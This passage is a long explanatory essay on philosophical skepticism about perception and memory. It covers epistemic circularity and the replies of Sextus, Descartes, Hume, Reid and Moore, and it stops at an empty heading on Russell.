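# Can We Take the Reliability of Perception and Memory for Granted in Answering Skepticism?

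## What the skeptic asks about perception and memory

Skepticism about perception and memory is the view that our senses and memories give us no knowledge, and perhaps not even justified belief, about the world around us or the past. Hardly anyone lives by this view, but philosophers take it seriously because a short argument leads to it from premises that look reasonable. They have disagreed since antiquity about where the argument goes wrong, if it does. The skeptic in these discussions may be a historical figure or an imagined opponent. The skeptic's complaint is that we have no good reason to think our senses and memories are reliable, because every reason we offer itself relies on the senses or memory. Someone can make this complaint without believing that our senses deceive us.

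A cook who suspects that her thermometer reads low can put a second one in the same pan. The second works whether or not the first does, so agreement between them is some evidence that the first is accurate. We have no such independent check on eyesight. In *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher William Alston (1986) uses the example of believing that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Another person can check this by looking, but that also relies on sight. A camera could record the scene, but someone has to look at the photographs. Even if we add a device to read the photographs, and more devices after that, someone eventually has to use their senses to read the result. Any check that takes time also relies on memory. To say that today's reading matches yesterday's, one has to remember yesterday's, or trust a written note and remember what the note was for.

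### The terms of the dispute

A source of belief, or faculty, is a way of forming or keeping beliefs, such as sight, memory or reasoning. Alston describes a source as a habit that leads from a certain kind of input to a certain kind of belief. For example, when it looks to us as though there is a tree ahead, we come to believe that there is one, unless we have a strong reason not to. It is hard to say how finely to divide sources (is the source sight, sight in good light, or sight of trees?), but the skeptic's problem arises however we divide them.

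A source is reliable if it tends to yield mostly true beliefs in the circumstances in which we normally use it. A good record is only evidence of this tendency, and a source can be reliable without one, as a new thermometer may be before anyone has taken a reading with it. A reliable source also doesn't have to work everywhere. Eyesight that works well in daylight still counts as reliable even though it fails in thick fog and would fail in a world where a demon manufactured all our experiences.

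Knowledge requires a true belief that is not true merely by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Hal, a hypochondriac who can't help believing that he has a fatal illness. He does have one, but he has no evidence for it, so he is right by accident and does not know that he is ill. Philosophers still dispute what must be added to true belief to rule out luck, but the skeptic's argument does not depend on the details.

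Justification is the good standing that a belief can have even when it is false. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of Julia, who believes that her birthday is July 15. Her birth certificate, medical records and whole family all give that date. If somebody made a mistake on the day she was born, her belief is false but still justified. "Justified" can also mean only "not to blame". Someone who grew up in an isolated community may be blameless for believing things that have little chance of being true. A skeptic can grant that we are blameless for trusting our eyes, but denies that we have any reason to think the resulting beliefs are true.

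Philosophers disagree about what justifies a belief. Internalists hold that it must be something the believer can be aware of by reflection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* gives the example of someone who believes a company's shares will fall tomorrow. It explains that, for internalists, this person needs a reason they can appeal to, which the hidden workings of their own mind cannot provide. Externalists hold that facts the believer need not be aware of can also make a belief justified or known. If a tiger behind the tall grass causes someone to believe that a tiger is there, an externalist counts that connection in the belief's favor even if the person cannot say what revealed the tiger.

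The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Armstrong, an early externalist, compared such beliefs in 1973 with the readings of a good thermometer. The comparison fits because a thermometer can be accurate even if nobody has ever checked it. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers around the world to choose between internalism and externalism. Of the 1,621 who answered, about 51% accepted or leaned towards externalism and about 36% internalism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

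### The argument

The skeptic's argument has three steps.

1. A source justifies beliefs only if we have reason, independent of that source, to think it reliable.
2. Every reason to think perception or memory reliable depends on perception or memory.
3. So neither perception nor memory justifies any belief.

The skeptic concludes that the look of a cup on the table gives us no justification at all, not even weak justification, for believing in the cup. This is easy to confuse with the observation that our senses sometimes mislead us, but it is far more radical. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, concedes at the outset that perception gives us no certainty, and that all our present experiences could in principle be false. Most philosophers can accept this because they think a belief can be justified without a guarantee.

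The argument so far leaves open the possibility that memory could support perception and perception could support memory. We remember that our eyes have been reliable, and we check our memories against diaries and photographs. But what we remember is that things turned out, as far as we could see, to be as they had looked. That is evidence for eyesight only if we could see properly on those occasions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* gives a more general version of this reply. If we use a second source to show that the first is reliable, we need to show that the second is reliable too, and since we have only a limited number of sources, we must eventually return to one we have already used. The skeptic can therefore treat perception and memory as a single source and apply step 1 to the pair.

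The case for step 2 is mostly that the alternatives fail, and those Alston tries all rely on perception. One could argue that beliefs based on the senses must be mostly true because they let us predict and control events, but we find out that a prediction came true by looking. Different observers generally agree about what is in front of them, but we learn this by listening to them. Alston even imagines a science of ecology so advanced that one could infer the goldfinch's presence without seeing it, as astronomers inferred the existence of Neptune. Both the science and the particular facts fed into it would still rest on observations.

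The same holds for memory. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that nobody can defend the reliability of their own memory without using it. None of this proves that an independent argument is impossible, and Alston says he has not proved it. An argument from pure reasoning, of the kind Descartes attempted, might still succeed. Step 2 generalizes from failed attempts, though there are many of them and they fail in the same way.

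Step 1 draws its appeal from everyday cases. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, mentions trying to find out whether an old thermometer is accurate by reading it, and whether a suspected liar is truthful by asking him. Both tests are useless; the suspect, for example, will vouch for himself whether or not he is honest. Sosna also describes someone who tests their eyesight by looking at a desk, seeming to see a mug, and counting this as a success, then doing the same with a clock on the wall. After enough rounds they conclude that their eyes are reliable, but few of us would find this test convincing.

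These cases may be weaker support for step 1 because in each of them somebody already doubts the source. Once we have a reason to distrust a thermometer, we plausibly need independent evidence before relying on it again, but it does not follow that we needed such evidence before the doubt arose. Sosna raises this possibility but finds that it does not remove the worry, because a test that uses only a source's own output would seem to pass any source, good or bad.

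It is also important to distinguish step 1 from the weaker claim that a source justifies beliefs only if it *is* reliable. Reliabilists accept the weaker claim, but they deny that we must have established the source's reliability, or have grounds for it, before the source can justify beliefs. Sosa similarly distinguishes satisfying a condition from ascertaining that one satisfies it. Requiring people to ascertain reliability has the awkward consequence that small children, who have no grounds for any view about the reliability of sight, have no justified beliefs about the toys in front of them.

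Philosophers answer the skeptic by rejecting different steps. Many reject step 1. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* names Alvin Goldman, Robert Nozick and Ernest Sosa among those who deny that we must know a source to be reliable before it can give us knowledge. Others keep a similar requirement but drop the word "independent", so that trust in the source and trust in its reports may support each other.

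Others reject step 2, and Pryor collects several ways of doing so. One is to claim a general presumption in favor of our senses, which stands until something defeats it. Another is to argue, from reason alone, that experiences as orderly as ours are unlikely to be the product of a dream or a demon. A third is to argue that we have some non-perceptual reason to believe in a God who would not have given us grossly unreliable senses. Pryor finds none of these fully convincing.

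One can also accept the skeptic's conclusion. Someone who does can still look before crossing the road, because the skeptic doesn't dispute that relying on our faculties is the practical thing to do. In the PhilPapers survey, only about 5% of the philosophers who answered accepted or leaned towards skepticism about the external world.

### Three ways of taking reliability for granted

People on both sides accuse each other of taking things for granted, but they do not always mean the same thing by it. A driver who brakes at a red light relies on her eyesight, but she does not reason that her eyes are reliable and that the light must therefore be red. She may never have thought about whether her eyes are reliable. Alston would say that she assumes "in practice" that sight is reliable, meaning that she acts as someone who believed it would act.

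A witness who tells a court, "My eyesight is excellent, so the man I saw was the defendant", uses the reliability of his eyes as a stated premise in his argument.

Whether the witness is justified in believing that his eyesight is reliable is a separate question. He may have had his eyes tested last month, or he may believe it out of vanity. An eye test gives him independent grounds because it relies on the eyes of the optician and of everyone who helped to standardize the chart. Their eyes serve as a check on his, as a second thermometer does on the first. Human eyesight as a whole can't be checked this way, because any optician would be relying on it.

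The skeptic accepts that we rely on perception and memory in practice, and relies on them as much as anyone when reading an opponent's book, but concludes that we are not justified in holding the beliefs we get from them. According to Alston, relying on them in practice neither requires nor supplies a justified belief that they are reliable. An argument for their reliability is plainly mistaken if it uses that reliability as a premise, because it then assumes its own conclusion. But an argument can depend on eyesight without including its reliability as a premise, as when someone reports that they believed there was a goldfinch and that there was one, having found out both in the ordinary way. Philosophers call this fault epistemic circularity, and whether it is as bad as assuming the conclusion is one of the main points of dispute.

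### Four questions an answer might address

An answer to the skeptic can succeed in one respect and fail in another, and much of the disagreement about whether a reply works comes from people not saying what it was supposed to do.

The skeptic asks whether perception and memory give us knowledge in our actual situation. A toddler who sees a ball roll under the sofa knows where the ball is, if anyone knows anything, even though she has no theory of eyesight. An externalist can say that she knows this as long as her eyes are in fact reliable, and that nothing more is needed from her or from us.

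Can we come to know that perception and memory are reliable? Someone might know a great deal by sight without knowing how reliable sight is, just as a cook can read the right temperature off a thermometer without knowing its margin of error. The worry about using a faculty to test itself is strongest for this question. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) raises a question on the other side: if a method of forming beliefs is legitimate, why shouldn't we use it to certify its own legitimacy?

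Whether we can persuade a doubter depends on what kind of doubter they are. Pryor distinguishes an ambitious project, refuting the skeptic using only premises the skeptic accepts, from a modest one, satisfying ourselves that we have knowledge and finding where the skeptical argument fails. He thinks the ambitious project is unlikely to succeed. Alston agrees that someone who completely distrusted their senses, even in practice, would have no reason to accept any premise based on perception. But he thinks the more usual doubter is like Descartes, who keeps relying on his senses while wondering whether he has any grounds for doing so, and that an argument may help such a person even if it is useless against total distrust.

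A person can know something without being able to persuade anyone else of it. A woman who spent the evening alone at home knows that she did not commit the burglary across town, even if she has no evidence to offer a jury. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on circularity draws a similar distinction between justifying a conclusion and convincing an audience of it, but allows that the distinction may not be sharp. An old tradition ties knowledge to the ability to defend oneself in debate, and our discomfort with using a source to establish its own reliability may suggest that the tradition was partly right.

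Can we explain how perception and memory give us knowledge without assuming that they do? This question arises even if nobody has doubts about the goldfinch, because it concerns how human beings know anything at all through their senses and memories. We can explain how one person knew about one bird by mentioning the light, the distance and the state of their eyes. But if we explain all perceptual knowledge this way, we rely on facts about light and eyes that people learned by perception.

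An externalist may reply that the explanation is complete once we have said what knowledge consists in, which is that if our faculties are reliable, the beliefs they produce can be knowledge. Critics find this unsatisfying because we can still ask whether our faculties *are* reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on internalism reports Armstrong's answer to this kind of complaint. A good definition of an albino might not help us find one, and likewise a correct account of justification need not help us discover which of our beliefs are justified. Whether that is enough depends on what we wanted from a theory of knowledge, and someone who wanted to know whether to trust their own eyes will probably feel that a definition does not answer their question.

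## From Sextus to Reid: the first arguments about circular proof

Ancient skeptics argued that nobody can establish the reliability of a source of belief without relying on that source or another. The fullest surviving account of their arguments is by Sextus Empiricus, a member of the Pyrrhonian school, named after the Greek philosopher Pyrrho. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, he probably lived in the second or third century CE, and his school asked whether it is rational to hold beliefs, whereas modern skeptics ask whether knowledge is possible.

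### Sextus and the problem of the criterion

In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus Empiricus starts from conflicts between appearances. For example, the same tower looks round from a distance and square from close up. To decide which appearance to believe, we need a way of telling true ones from false ones, which Greek philosophers called a criterion. In a passage in *The Pyrrhonians*, a course handout of his texts, Sextus counts sight and hearing as criteria, along with scales and rulers. He also says it would be a pity to take great trouble over rulers and balances while neglecting the criterion "in us", which people use to test them.

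Philosophers disagreed about what the right criterion was. Sextus argues, in a passage that Floridi (1993), in *The problem of the justification of a theory of knowledge*, quotes, that they cannot settle this. They need an accepted criterion to decide the dispute, and they must decide the dispute before they have an accepted criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on epistemic circularity restates the problem in terms of reliable sources, as two conditions:

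1. We can know that a belief from a source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some of the beliefs it gives us are true.

Each condition seems reasonable on its own. We want to know whether a newspaper is accurate before we rely on its reports, and we find out by checking whether some of its reports were true. But together the conditions make knowledge impossible. Suppose a woman remembers locking her front door. The first condition implies that she knows she locked it only if she already knows that her memory is reliable. The second implies that she knows her memory is reliable only if she already knows that some of her memories are true. She would therefore need each piece of knowledge before she could get the other.

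She could go back and try the door. The second condition allows this, since it does not require her to confirm her memories by memory. But the first condition applies to sight and touch too, so she would already have to know that they are reliable. Sextus considers three ways of escaping this problem, using arguments that he attributes to "later Sceptics" and historians credit to the philosopher Agrippa.

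One option is to keep supporting each source with another. Sextus objects that we would then have no starting point. The encyclopedia entry adds that we have only a finite number of sources, so we would eventually have to reuse one.

Sources of belief might instead support each other. Sextus imagines a dispute about something we perceive. If we settle it by another perception, that perception needs support too. If we settle it by reasoning, we rely on something philosophers also dispute. If we then defend reasoning by appeal to perception, we are using each to establish the other. Sextus concludes that we should suspend judgment about both.

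The remaining way out is to assume something without proof. Sextus replies that anyone else may assume the opposite and deserve just as much credence. He adds that if the assumption is true, we make it suspect by assuming it instead of proving it, and if it is false, everything we build on it is unsound. Finally, if assuming something could establish it, we could assume the disputed conclusion itself instead of arguing for it.

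I think the point about opposite assumptions carries most of the weight here.

It is fair in a debate, where merely asserting something gives the other side no reason to accept it, but it less clearly applies to a person's trust in her own memory. The woman at her door did not choose that trust, and she could not adopt the opposite assumption if she tried. Sextus could answer that being unable to believe otherwise is no evidence that a belief is true. Hume and Reid both begin from the fact that we cannot help trusting our senses, but they draw opposite conclusions about this answer.

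The word "first" matters in both conditions. It makes the first condition stronger than what Stewart Cohen later called the KR principle, on which a source gives us knowledge only if we know that it is reliable, whether or not we know this beforehand. Without "first", a person might come to know that a source is reliable at the same time as they come to know what it tells them. The word also makes the circle worse than the epistemic circularity of checking one's eyesight by looking, because someone who does that at least has premises, while the woman at her door can never acquire one.

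Roderick Chisholm, the American philosopher who revived the problem in the twentieth century, thought there were only three responses to it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, he called them particularism, methodism and skepticism. Particularists start with particular things they take to be true, such as "this is a hand", and work out criteria from them. Methodists start with a criterion, such as "trust only what comes from the senses", and use it to sort beliefs. Skeptics hold that we cannot do either until we have done the other. Chisholm argued that all three beg the question, and that the skeptics do so by assuming that each starting point depends on the other.

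Chisholm preferred particularism, mainly because it lets us make progress, and argued in its favor that we do know many things. As the encyclopedia entry points out, this restates the assumption without defending it. But his point about the skeptics seems right. Someone who accepts both conditions has to give up all knowledge, and someone who is more certain of knowing some things than of either condition can reasonably take the argument as a reason to reject one of them.

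Sextus might not have minded this reply, because he wanted to produce arguments against a criterion as strong as those for it, not to prove that there is none. He hoped that people would then suspend judgment and find peace of mind. He grants that honey appears sweet, and doubts only whether it is sweet in its own nature. He accepts that skeptics have to act, and says they follow appearances, natural needs, local customs and the skills of their trade without holding opinions about how things really are. He compares his own formulas to purgative drugs, which leave the body along with what they flush out. This protects him from the complaint that he relies on reasoning to attack reasoning, but if his arguments cancel themselves, a reader who feels no pull towards suspending judgment may wonder why they should.

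### Descartes and the God who does not deceive

The French essayist Michel de Montaigne took up the problem in the late sixteenth century, after a Latin translation of the *Outlines* appeared in 1562. In his version, we need an instrument to judge appearances, a demonstration to verify the instrument, and an instrument to verify the demonstration, which puts us on a "wheel". Floridi thinks this is so close to Sextus that it is probably a paraphrase.

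René Descartes wanted to avoid circular proof. In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641) he resolved to set aside every belief he could find any reason to doubt and see whether any remained. He recalls dreaming that he was sitting by the fire in his dressing gown when he was undressed in bed. He can find no sure sign that he is not dreaming now, because he could dream any sign he looked for. This doubt affects his beliefs about the fire and the gown, but it does not seem to affect arithmetic, since two and three make five whether he is asleep or awake.

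Descartes's second doubt is broader: a powerful deceiver may have given him a mind that goes wrong even about what seems most obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes' Epistemology* argues that his underlying worry is that his own mind may be faulty, and that readers often misunderstand the doubt by focusing on the deceiver's power. Descartes says that someone who prefers not to believe in an all-powerful maker is no better off, because the less powerful the cause of our existence, the more likely we are to be defective.

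Descartes argues that even a deceiver could not make it false that he exists while he is thinking. He perceives this "clearly and distinctly", and while he does so he cannot doubt it. He would like to adopt the rule that whatever he perceives in this way is true. But a deceiver might have made him go wrong even about what he perceives clearly and distinctly, so he tries to prove that his maker is no deceiver. His main argument is that he has an idea of an infinite and perfect being. He holds that a cause must have at least as much reality as its effect contains. Since he is finite and imperfect, he concludes that the idea must come from a being who really is infinite and perfect. Such a being would not deceive him, because deception is a defect.

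He then uses God to restore his trust in the senses. We have a strong natural tendency to believe that our sensory experiences come from bodies, and no faculty that would reveal it if they came from somewhere else. God would be a deceiver if that tendency led us wrong, so bodies exist. Descartes also returns to dreaming. Memory connects our waking experiences, but not our dreams, with the rest of our lives, and since God is no deceiver, we can rely on this difference to tell waking from dreaming. For Descartes, our trust in perception and memory depends on God's honesty, which we learn of by reasoning.

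The theologian Antoine Arnauld saw a problem with the last step. His objection appears in *The Cartesian Circle*, a selection from the objections and replies that Descartes published with the book. Descartes relies on God's existence to be sure that his clear and distinct perceptions are true, but he can be sure that God exists only by perceiving it clearly and distinctly. This is Sextus's problem again, because Descartes cannot trust the results of clear and distinct perception until he knows that it is reliable, and he needs one of those results to know that. Floridi notes that the philosopher Pierre Gassendi made the connection in 1644, when he accused Descartes of falling into a *diallelus*, the Greek term for this kind of circle.

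Descartes replied that he had meant conclusions that we remember. While we attend to a proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, we cannot doubt it. Later we may remember only that we once proved it, and then we can wonder whether we have the kind of mind that gets such things wrong. Someone who knows that God is no deceiver can dismiss this doubt. He concluded that an atheist can be clearly aware of the truth about triangles but does not have "true knowledge" of it, because someone could always raise the doubt and the atheist could not dismiss it.

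On a simple reading of this reply, God guarantees only remembered proofs. We need no guarantee for what we are attending to now, and we can attend to the proof of God's existence in this way. Once we have been through it, we can rely on it when we recall other proofs. This reading would remove the circle and fits what Descartes says to Arnauld.

Many readers reject it, partly because Descartes says in the Fifth Meditation that the certainty of all other things depends on God, so that without this "nothing can ever be perfectly known". He makes no exception for what he is attending to at the moment. The Stanford entry quotes several such passages and reports that scholars disagree about how far the deceiver doubt extends. Some think it can't reach "I exist" and a few other truths. Others think it reaches everything, so they have to explain how a proof could remove a doubt about its own premises.

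The simple reading also seems to mistake Descartes's worry. When he looks back at the triangle, he mainly fears that his mind was defective when he found the proof convincing, not that he has misremembered it. The doubt arises when he remembers the proof, but it is about clear and distinct perception, including his perception of the proof of God. If he answers by recalling that he proved God's existence, he relies on a remembered proof, which is the kind of thing he was worried about. He could go through the proof again, but this would only once again make him unable to doubt it. Parmar, in an essay on Descartes's problem with circles, likewise concludes that the memory reading clears Descartes of Arnauld's charge but involves him in a different circle.

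If the reading is that God guarantees our memory itself, it claims too much, because people sometimes remember proving things they never proved. A guarantee that whatever we clearly perceived is true does not help someone who is wrong about having clearly perceived it.

In *Demons, Dreamers, and Madmen* (1970), Harry Frankfurt offered a more modest interpretation. He read Descartes as showing that our most careful reasoning leads us to conclude that reason is trustworthy, not that a deceiver made us, rather than as proving by some independent standard that reason is reliable. Such a result would count against the skeptic's suggestion that careful reasoning undermines itself. But a defective mind could consistently judge itself trustworthy too. The argument also depends on Descartes's proof of God, and few philosophers today accept the principle about the causes of ideas that the proof relies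 on.

### Hume on the senses

In *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume called the attempt to prove the senses reliable by appealing to God's honesty a "very unexpected circuit". He argued that if God's honesty guaranteed our perceptions, our senses would never mislead us, and they sometimes do. He added that once we doubt the external world, we will struggle to find arguments for God's existence.

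Hume asks how we could learn that external objects cause our perceptions. He takes this to be a question of fact, which only experience could settle. We learn that fire causes smoke by observing the two together. To learn in the same way that tables cause table-perceptions, we would have to observe tables and table-perceptions together. But according to Hume, nothing is ever present to the mind except perceptions. We can compare one perception with another, as when we touch what we have seen, but we can never compare a perception with an external object. So experience cannot answer the question. Our experience would be the same if our perceptions came from the mind itself or from some unknown spirit.

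This argument is stronger than the observation that attempts to check the senses have failed so far, because it gives a reason why any such check must fail. It depends on two assumptions. The first is that we can infer a cause only after observing it together with its effect. But scientists seem to infer causes that nobody has observed, such as atoms, because they explain what we do observe, and some later replies to the skeptic rely on such inferences. The second assumption is that we are only ever aware of our own perceptions. Hume supports it by arguing that a table seems to shrink as we walk away, although the real table doesn't change, so what we see cannot be the table itself.

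Hume had raised a similar difficulty about memory in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), where he argued that we cannot bring back a past experience to compare with our present memory of it. He thought we tell memories from imaginings mainly by their greater force and liveliness, which is a fact about how they feel now.

In the *Treatise*, Hume also asks why we believe in bodies, given that no argument led us to do so. He answers that the imagination is responsible. The mountains and houses outside his window look the same after he shuts his eyes and opens them again. When he comes back to his fire after an hour, it has burned down, but in the way he is used to seeing fires burn down. We naturally fill the gaps by supposing that the objects were there all along. Hume doesn't think this habit makes the belief reasonable, and says he cannot see how such "trivial qualities of the fancy" could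 lead to a solid system.

Hume nevertheless opens the discussion by saying that it is pointless to ask whether there are bodies, because we must take that for granted in all our reasoning. In the same passage, he says that the skeptic too has to accept the existence of bodies, although no philosophical argument can support it. Nature, he explains, did not leave the matter to our choice, because it was too important to trust to our uncertain reasoning. We take bodies for granted as a driver relies on her eyes at a red light. Hume does not claim that we are justified in doing so, so his remark does not answer the skeptic.

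Hume thereby concedes almost everything that the skeptic of the three-step argument wanted, since that skeptic never disputed that we will go on trusting our senses. Hume does deny that anyone could live as Sextus recommends. At the end of the discussion he admits that he feels inclined to put no faith in his senses at all, recommends "carelessness and in-attention" as the only remedy, and predicts that within an hour his reader will again be convinced that there is an external world.

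P. F. Strawson, in *Skepticism and Naturalism* (1985), followed Hume in holding that arguing for or against our belief in bodies is idle, because no argument gave us the belief and none could make us give it up. This may be a good reason to spend one's time on other things. But arguments would also be idle for a person who could not stop believing in his own good luck, and we would not think better of his belief because of that.

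### Reid's first principles

Thomas Reid, a Scottish minister and professor who had once accepted much of the same theory of the mind, thought Hume had reasoned correctly from a bad starting point. He denied that we perceive only our own ideas or perceptions. In his view, when we see a tree, we form a conception of it and at once believe that it exists, without inferring this from anything. In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785) he argued that Hume's example of the table supports the opposite conclusion. By the laws of geometry, a real table of fixed size must look smaller from further away, so we should expect the shrinking appearance if we are seeing the real table.

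This reply removes one of Hume's reasons for thinking that we never perceive objects, but it does not show that our senses are reliable. A skeptic can accept that perception feels direct and still ask why we should trust it. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764), Reid answers the skeptic by asking why we should trust reason more than perception. He says they "came both out of the same shop", and if the maker gave us one faulty faculty, nothing would prevent him from giving us another.

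This argument works well against someone who, like Descartes, trusts reason and demands a reasoned proof that the senses are reliable. The fact that the senses sometimes mislead us doesn't justify treating them differently, because people also make mistakes in arithmetic, and they often discover them by looking at the page again. The argument does not help against a skeptic who distrusts reason too, because it shows only that reason and perception deserve the same treatment. Reid recognizes this, and says in the *Essays* that if someone refuses to believe anything until we prove that our faculties are sound, no argument can change his mind, and we have to leave him to his skepticism.

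Reid also doesn't think we should try to give such a proof. If somebody questions a man's honesty, he says, it would be ridiculous to settle it by asking the man himself. He thinks it is just as absurd to use reasoning to prove that reasoning is trustworthy. He charges Descartes with this mistake, because if our faculties deceive us, they may also have deceived us in the proof of God.

If we ask a stranger whether he is honest, his answer tells us nothing, because an honest man and a liar would both say yes. But we can ask someone else about him, and we would be foolish not to. When we question all our faculties together, we have nothing else to check them against. Sextus would conclude that we should suspend judgment. Reid concludes that we were wrong to demand a proof, because every proof has to start from principles that we accept without proof.

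He calls these first principles, and lists twelve that concern contingent truths, meaning truths that could have been otherwise. Three of them deal directly with the skeptic's questions:

- The things that we distinctly remember really happened.
- The things that we distinctly perceive by our senses really exist, and are what we perceive them to be.
- The natural faculties by which we distinguish truth from error are not fallacious.

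Reid looks for several marks of a first principle. People in all ages and nations believe it, children believe it before anyone could have taught them, nobody can do without it in practice, and denying it should strike us as absurd, not merely false. These marks help us tell a real first principle from a prejudice, and they partly answer Sextus's complaint that anyone may assume the opposite. But they do not amount to a proof. We learn what other nations believe by listening and reading, so an argument from these marks to the reliability of our senses would be circular in the way Reid warned against.

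This position rejects the second condition in the problem of the criterion. It holds that we can know our faculties are reliable without first learning it from their results. It is hard to see how. The encyclopedia entry on circularity contrasts this with our knowledge that all triangles have three angles, which we can see is true just by thinking about triangles, because it could not have been false. But our faculties could have been unreliable, and it seems that we can't learn whether they are reliable just by thinking about the idea of a faculty. If we examine particular cases instead, we are again checking our faculties by their results.

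Reid says that we know first principles through common sense, by which he means the ability to judge what is self-evident. According to the entry, this raises the question of whether common sense is reliable. If our only reason to think so comes from common sense, then we are relying on it to establish its own reliability, just as we relied on the man's own word when we asked him about his honesty. And if we must know that a source is reliable before it can give us any knowledge, then we would have to know that common sense is reliable before we could learn this from common sense.

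A defender of Reid can drop "before" and say that common sense gives us, at the same moment, the knowledge that our faculties are reliable and the knowledge that common sense itself is reliable. Reid suggests something like this when he compares evidence to light, which makes itself visible as well as other things. The entry agrees that this position is consistent but objects that it makes knowledge of our own reliability even easier to get than a circular argument does. If most of a guru's sayings seem true but we have only his word for them, that is not a good reason to trust him, and his announcement that he is trustworthy is hardly a better one.

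The modern Reidian reply, which Michael Bergmann defended in 2004, is that relying on a source to confirm itself is harmful when we already doubt the source and can be harmless when we don't. This explains why the guru's announcement is worthless, since most of us have good reason to be suspicious of gurus. The reply is less convincing about someone who has no opinion of the guru. That person has no doubts about him, but the announcement still seems a poor way to learn that he is reliable.

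There may be a better defense of Reid that relies less on common sense. James Van Cleve pointed out in 1999 that Reid's principles can be read in two ways. The principle about memory might mean that we directly know a single general truth, that whatever we distinctly remember really happened. Or it might mean that we directly know each thing we distinctly remember. On the second reading, the woman who remembers locking her door knows that she did so without knowing anything about memory in general, and nobody has to rely on common sense to know a contingent general truth.

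This fits Reid's account of perception, in which belief in the tree comes with seeing it. It also fits his remark that the principle that our faculties are sound governs all our opinions, though nobody thinks about it except when considering the grounds of skepticism. But it amounts to rejecting the first condition instead of the second, since the woman now knows something by memory before she knows that memory is reliable. She could then collect many such memories, note that they are true, and conclude that her memory is excellent. Reid thought it ridiculous to ask the man about his own honesty, but it is not obvious that he could rule out her reasoning, which is very similar.

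## Moore, Quine and Stroud: answering with common sense and science, 1925 to 1984

Reid thought the skeptic was wrong to demand a proof that our faculties are reliable. The English philosopher G. E. Moore agreed that we know many things we cannot prove, but he thought it was easy to prove that there are things outside our minds. In *A Defence of Common Sense* (1925) he listed truths he claimed to know for certain, such as that he had a body and that the earth had existed for many years before he was born. He gave his best-known argument in 1939.

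### Moore's two hands

Moore (1962), in *Proof of an External World*, the text of a lecture he gave in 1939, was answering Immanuel Kant, who had called it a scandal that we must accept the existence of things outside us on faith. Moore held up one hand and said "Here is one hand", then held up the other and said "and here is another". He concluded that two human hands existed, and so that there were external things. He held that a rigorous proof has to meet three conditions:

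1. The premise must be different from the conclusion.
2. The person giving the proof must know the premise, and not merely believe it.
3. The conclusion must follow from the premise.

Moore's premise differs from his conclusion because it is more specific. The premise is that there is a hand here and another there, and the conclusion that two hands exist could be true even if the premise were false. The conclusion clearly follows, so the proof depends on whether Moore knew the premise. He said it would be absurd to suggest that he only believed it, and that one might as well suggest he did not know he was standing up and talking.

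We accept proofs like this all the time. If two people disagree about whether a page contains three misprints, one of them can settle it by pointing to each misprint. Moore also offered a proof about the past. He had held up two hands above the desk a little earlier, so external things had existed then. This premise depends on memory, so it would not help someone who wonders, as Moore's Cambridge colleague Bertrand Russell had, whether the world began five minutes ago with our memories already in place.

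Moore expected his audience to feel cheated because he thought they wanted him to prove the premise as well. Anyone who suspected that one of his hands was artificial could come up and press it, but he did not believe that a general proof was possible. For that, he would have to prove that he was not dreaming. He said he had conclusive evidence that he was awake, but he could not say what all of it was. He maintained that he could know things without being able to prove them. He thought he could show that the opposite view was wrong, but only by using premises that we do not know unless we already know of external things.

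So the proof cannot move someone who doubts that Moore can see his hands, though it may not have been meant to. Drawing on new archival evidence, Doulas argues in *Moore's Fourth Condition* (2026) that Moore was arguing against a kind of idealism, not radical skepticism. Idealists hold, roughly, that reality is mental, so an idealist might agree that here is a hand but dispute that it is something outside the mind. Most readers have nevertheless taken the proof as a reply to the skeptic, and philosophers such as Pryor and Crispin Wright disagree about what is wrong with it on that reading.

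### Being surer of the pencil

Moore's argument against Russell, in *Four Forms of Scepticism*, is more useful as a reply to the skeptic. Russell had denied that we know for certain such things as that this is a pencil. Moore found that this denial depended on four assumptions:

- We do not know such things immediately, that is, without basing them on anything else.
- They do not follow logically from anything we do know immediately.
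- If so, our belief in them rests on an argument from analogy or from past experience.
- An argument of that kind never gives certain knowledge.

Moore accepted all of these except the last. But he said he was more certain that he knew this was a pencil than he was of any of the four, including the three he accepted, and he thought this greater certainty was rational. He treated memory differently from sight. He thought he knew immediately that he had heard a certain sound a little while ago, but that he never knew immediately that the thing in front of him was a pencil.

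The same move works against the three-step argument about perception and memory, as it did against the problem of the criterion. Similarly, when a friend shows us a clever proof that one equals two, we are right to believe it contains a mistake before we have found it. We can usually go on to find the line that divides by zero, though. Moore had found the assumption he wanted to reject, but he had no explanation of how arguments from past experience could give certain knowledge. He said it was "terribly difficult" even to say in what sense his belief about the pencil was based on such an argument.

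Another question is what makes it rational to be surer of the pencil. Hume would have said that we are sure of it because of how our imagination works, which is no evidence that we are right. Moore ended by asking how we are to decide which of two things it is more rational to be certain of, and left the question open.

Moore treated dreaming in the same way in a lecture called *Certainty*. He agreed that if he did not know that he was awake, he did not know that he was standing up, but said this "cuts both ways". If he does know that he is standing up, he knows that he is awake. He thought his argument was as good as his opponent's unless one of them had better reasons for their starting point. He also thought that philosophers who argue from the fact that people have vivid dreams are inconsistent, since they claim to know that dreams have occurred. Someone who doesn't know whether he is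 awake may only be dreaming that people have had dreams.

In the same lecture, Moore conceded that if it was possible to have all his present experiences and memories while dreaming, he did not see how he could know that he was awake. He replied only that nobody had given a reason to think this was possible. But a skeptic can ask why it should be impossible, and Moore's reply to Russell suggests a better answer. There he granted that a demon could have produced his experience of the pencil, in the sense that this was compatible with everything he knew immediately, but he still claimed to know that no demon had.

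### Russell on physics and the senses

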